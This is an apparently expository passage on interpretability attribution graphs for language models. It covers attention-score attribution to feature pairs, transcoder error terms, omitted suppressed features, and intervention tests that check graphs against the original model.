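Ameisen and colleagues suggested extending the graphs by attributing attention scores to pairs of features. Before the softmax, a head's score between positions $i$ and $j$ is a product of two vectors. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, $x_i = \sum_a u_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b v_b$, the score splits into

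$$x_i^\top W x_j = \sum_{a,b} u_a^\top W v_b ,$$

where $W$ combines the head's query and key weights, and the normalisation scales are again fixed. One term might show that a feature for "the previous word was Aunt" at the first "Sally" matches a feature for "Aunt" at the end of the prompt. With a hundred features on each side, a single score has 10,000 terms, and several heads may share the work. The terms also explain the score rather than the attention weight, which depends on the scores of all the other positions too. Hanna and colleagues cite work by Kamath and others in 2025 that addresses the gap by adding sparse features for attention or the residual stream.

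Error terms hide other parts of the computation, because they influence later features but the graph doesn't show where they come from. The largest transcoder for Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. On one prompt, a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, error terms made up nearly everything on the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace what led the model to refuse.

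The graphs also show only active features. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" stay off when the model recognises the person in a question, because other features suppress them. That suppression is part of why the model answers, but by default the graphs omit both the suppressed features and their inputs. For the same reason, they would omit a backup that would take over after an ablation.

### Testing a graph on the original model

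Error terms make the simplified network reproduce every activation exactly on the chosen prompt, so a perfect match on that prompt is not evidence that the mechanisms are the same. Without the error terms and frozen values, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

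In the researchers' case studies, the responses usually went in the predicted direction, but the tests were lenient. They typically changed whole groups of features, often by flipping the sign of their activations, although a feature's activation is never negative in an ordinary run. They also chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. They kept attention patterns at their original values, so the tests couldn't reveal errors caused by freezing attention.

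Broader measurements gave more mixed results. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the simplified network and in the original, and compared the responses. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew over further layers, and the sizes of the responses diverged much more than their directions. They suspect that the frozen normalisation scales are responsible, since the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the simplified network does not.
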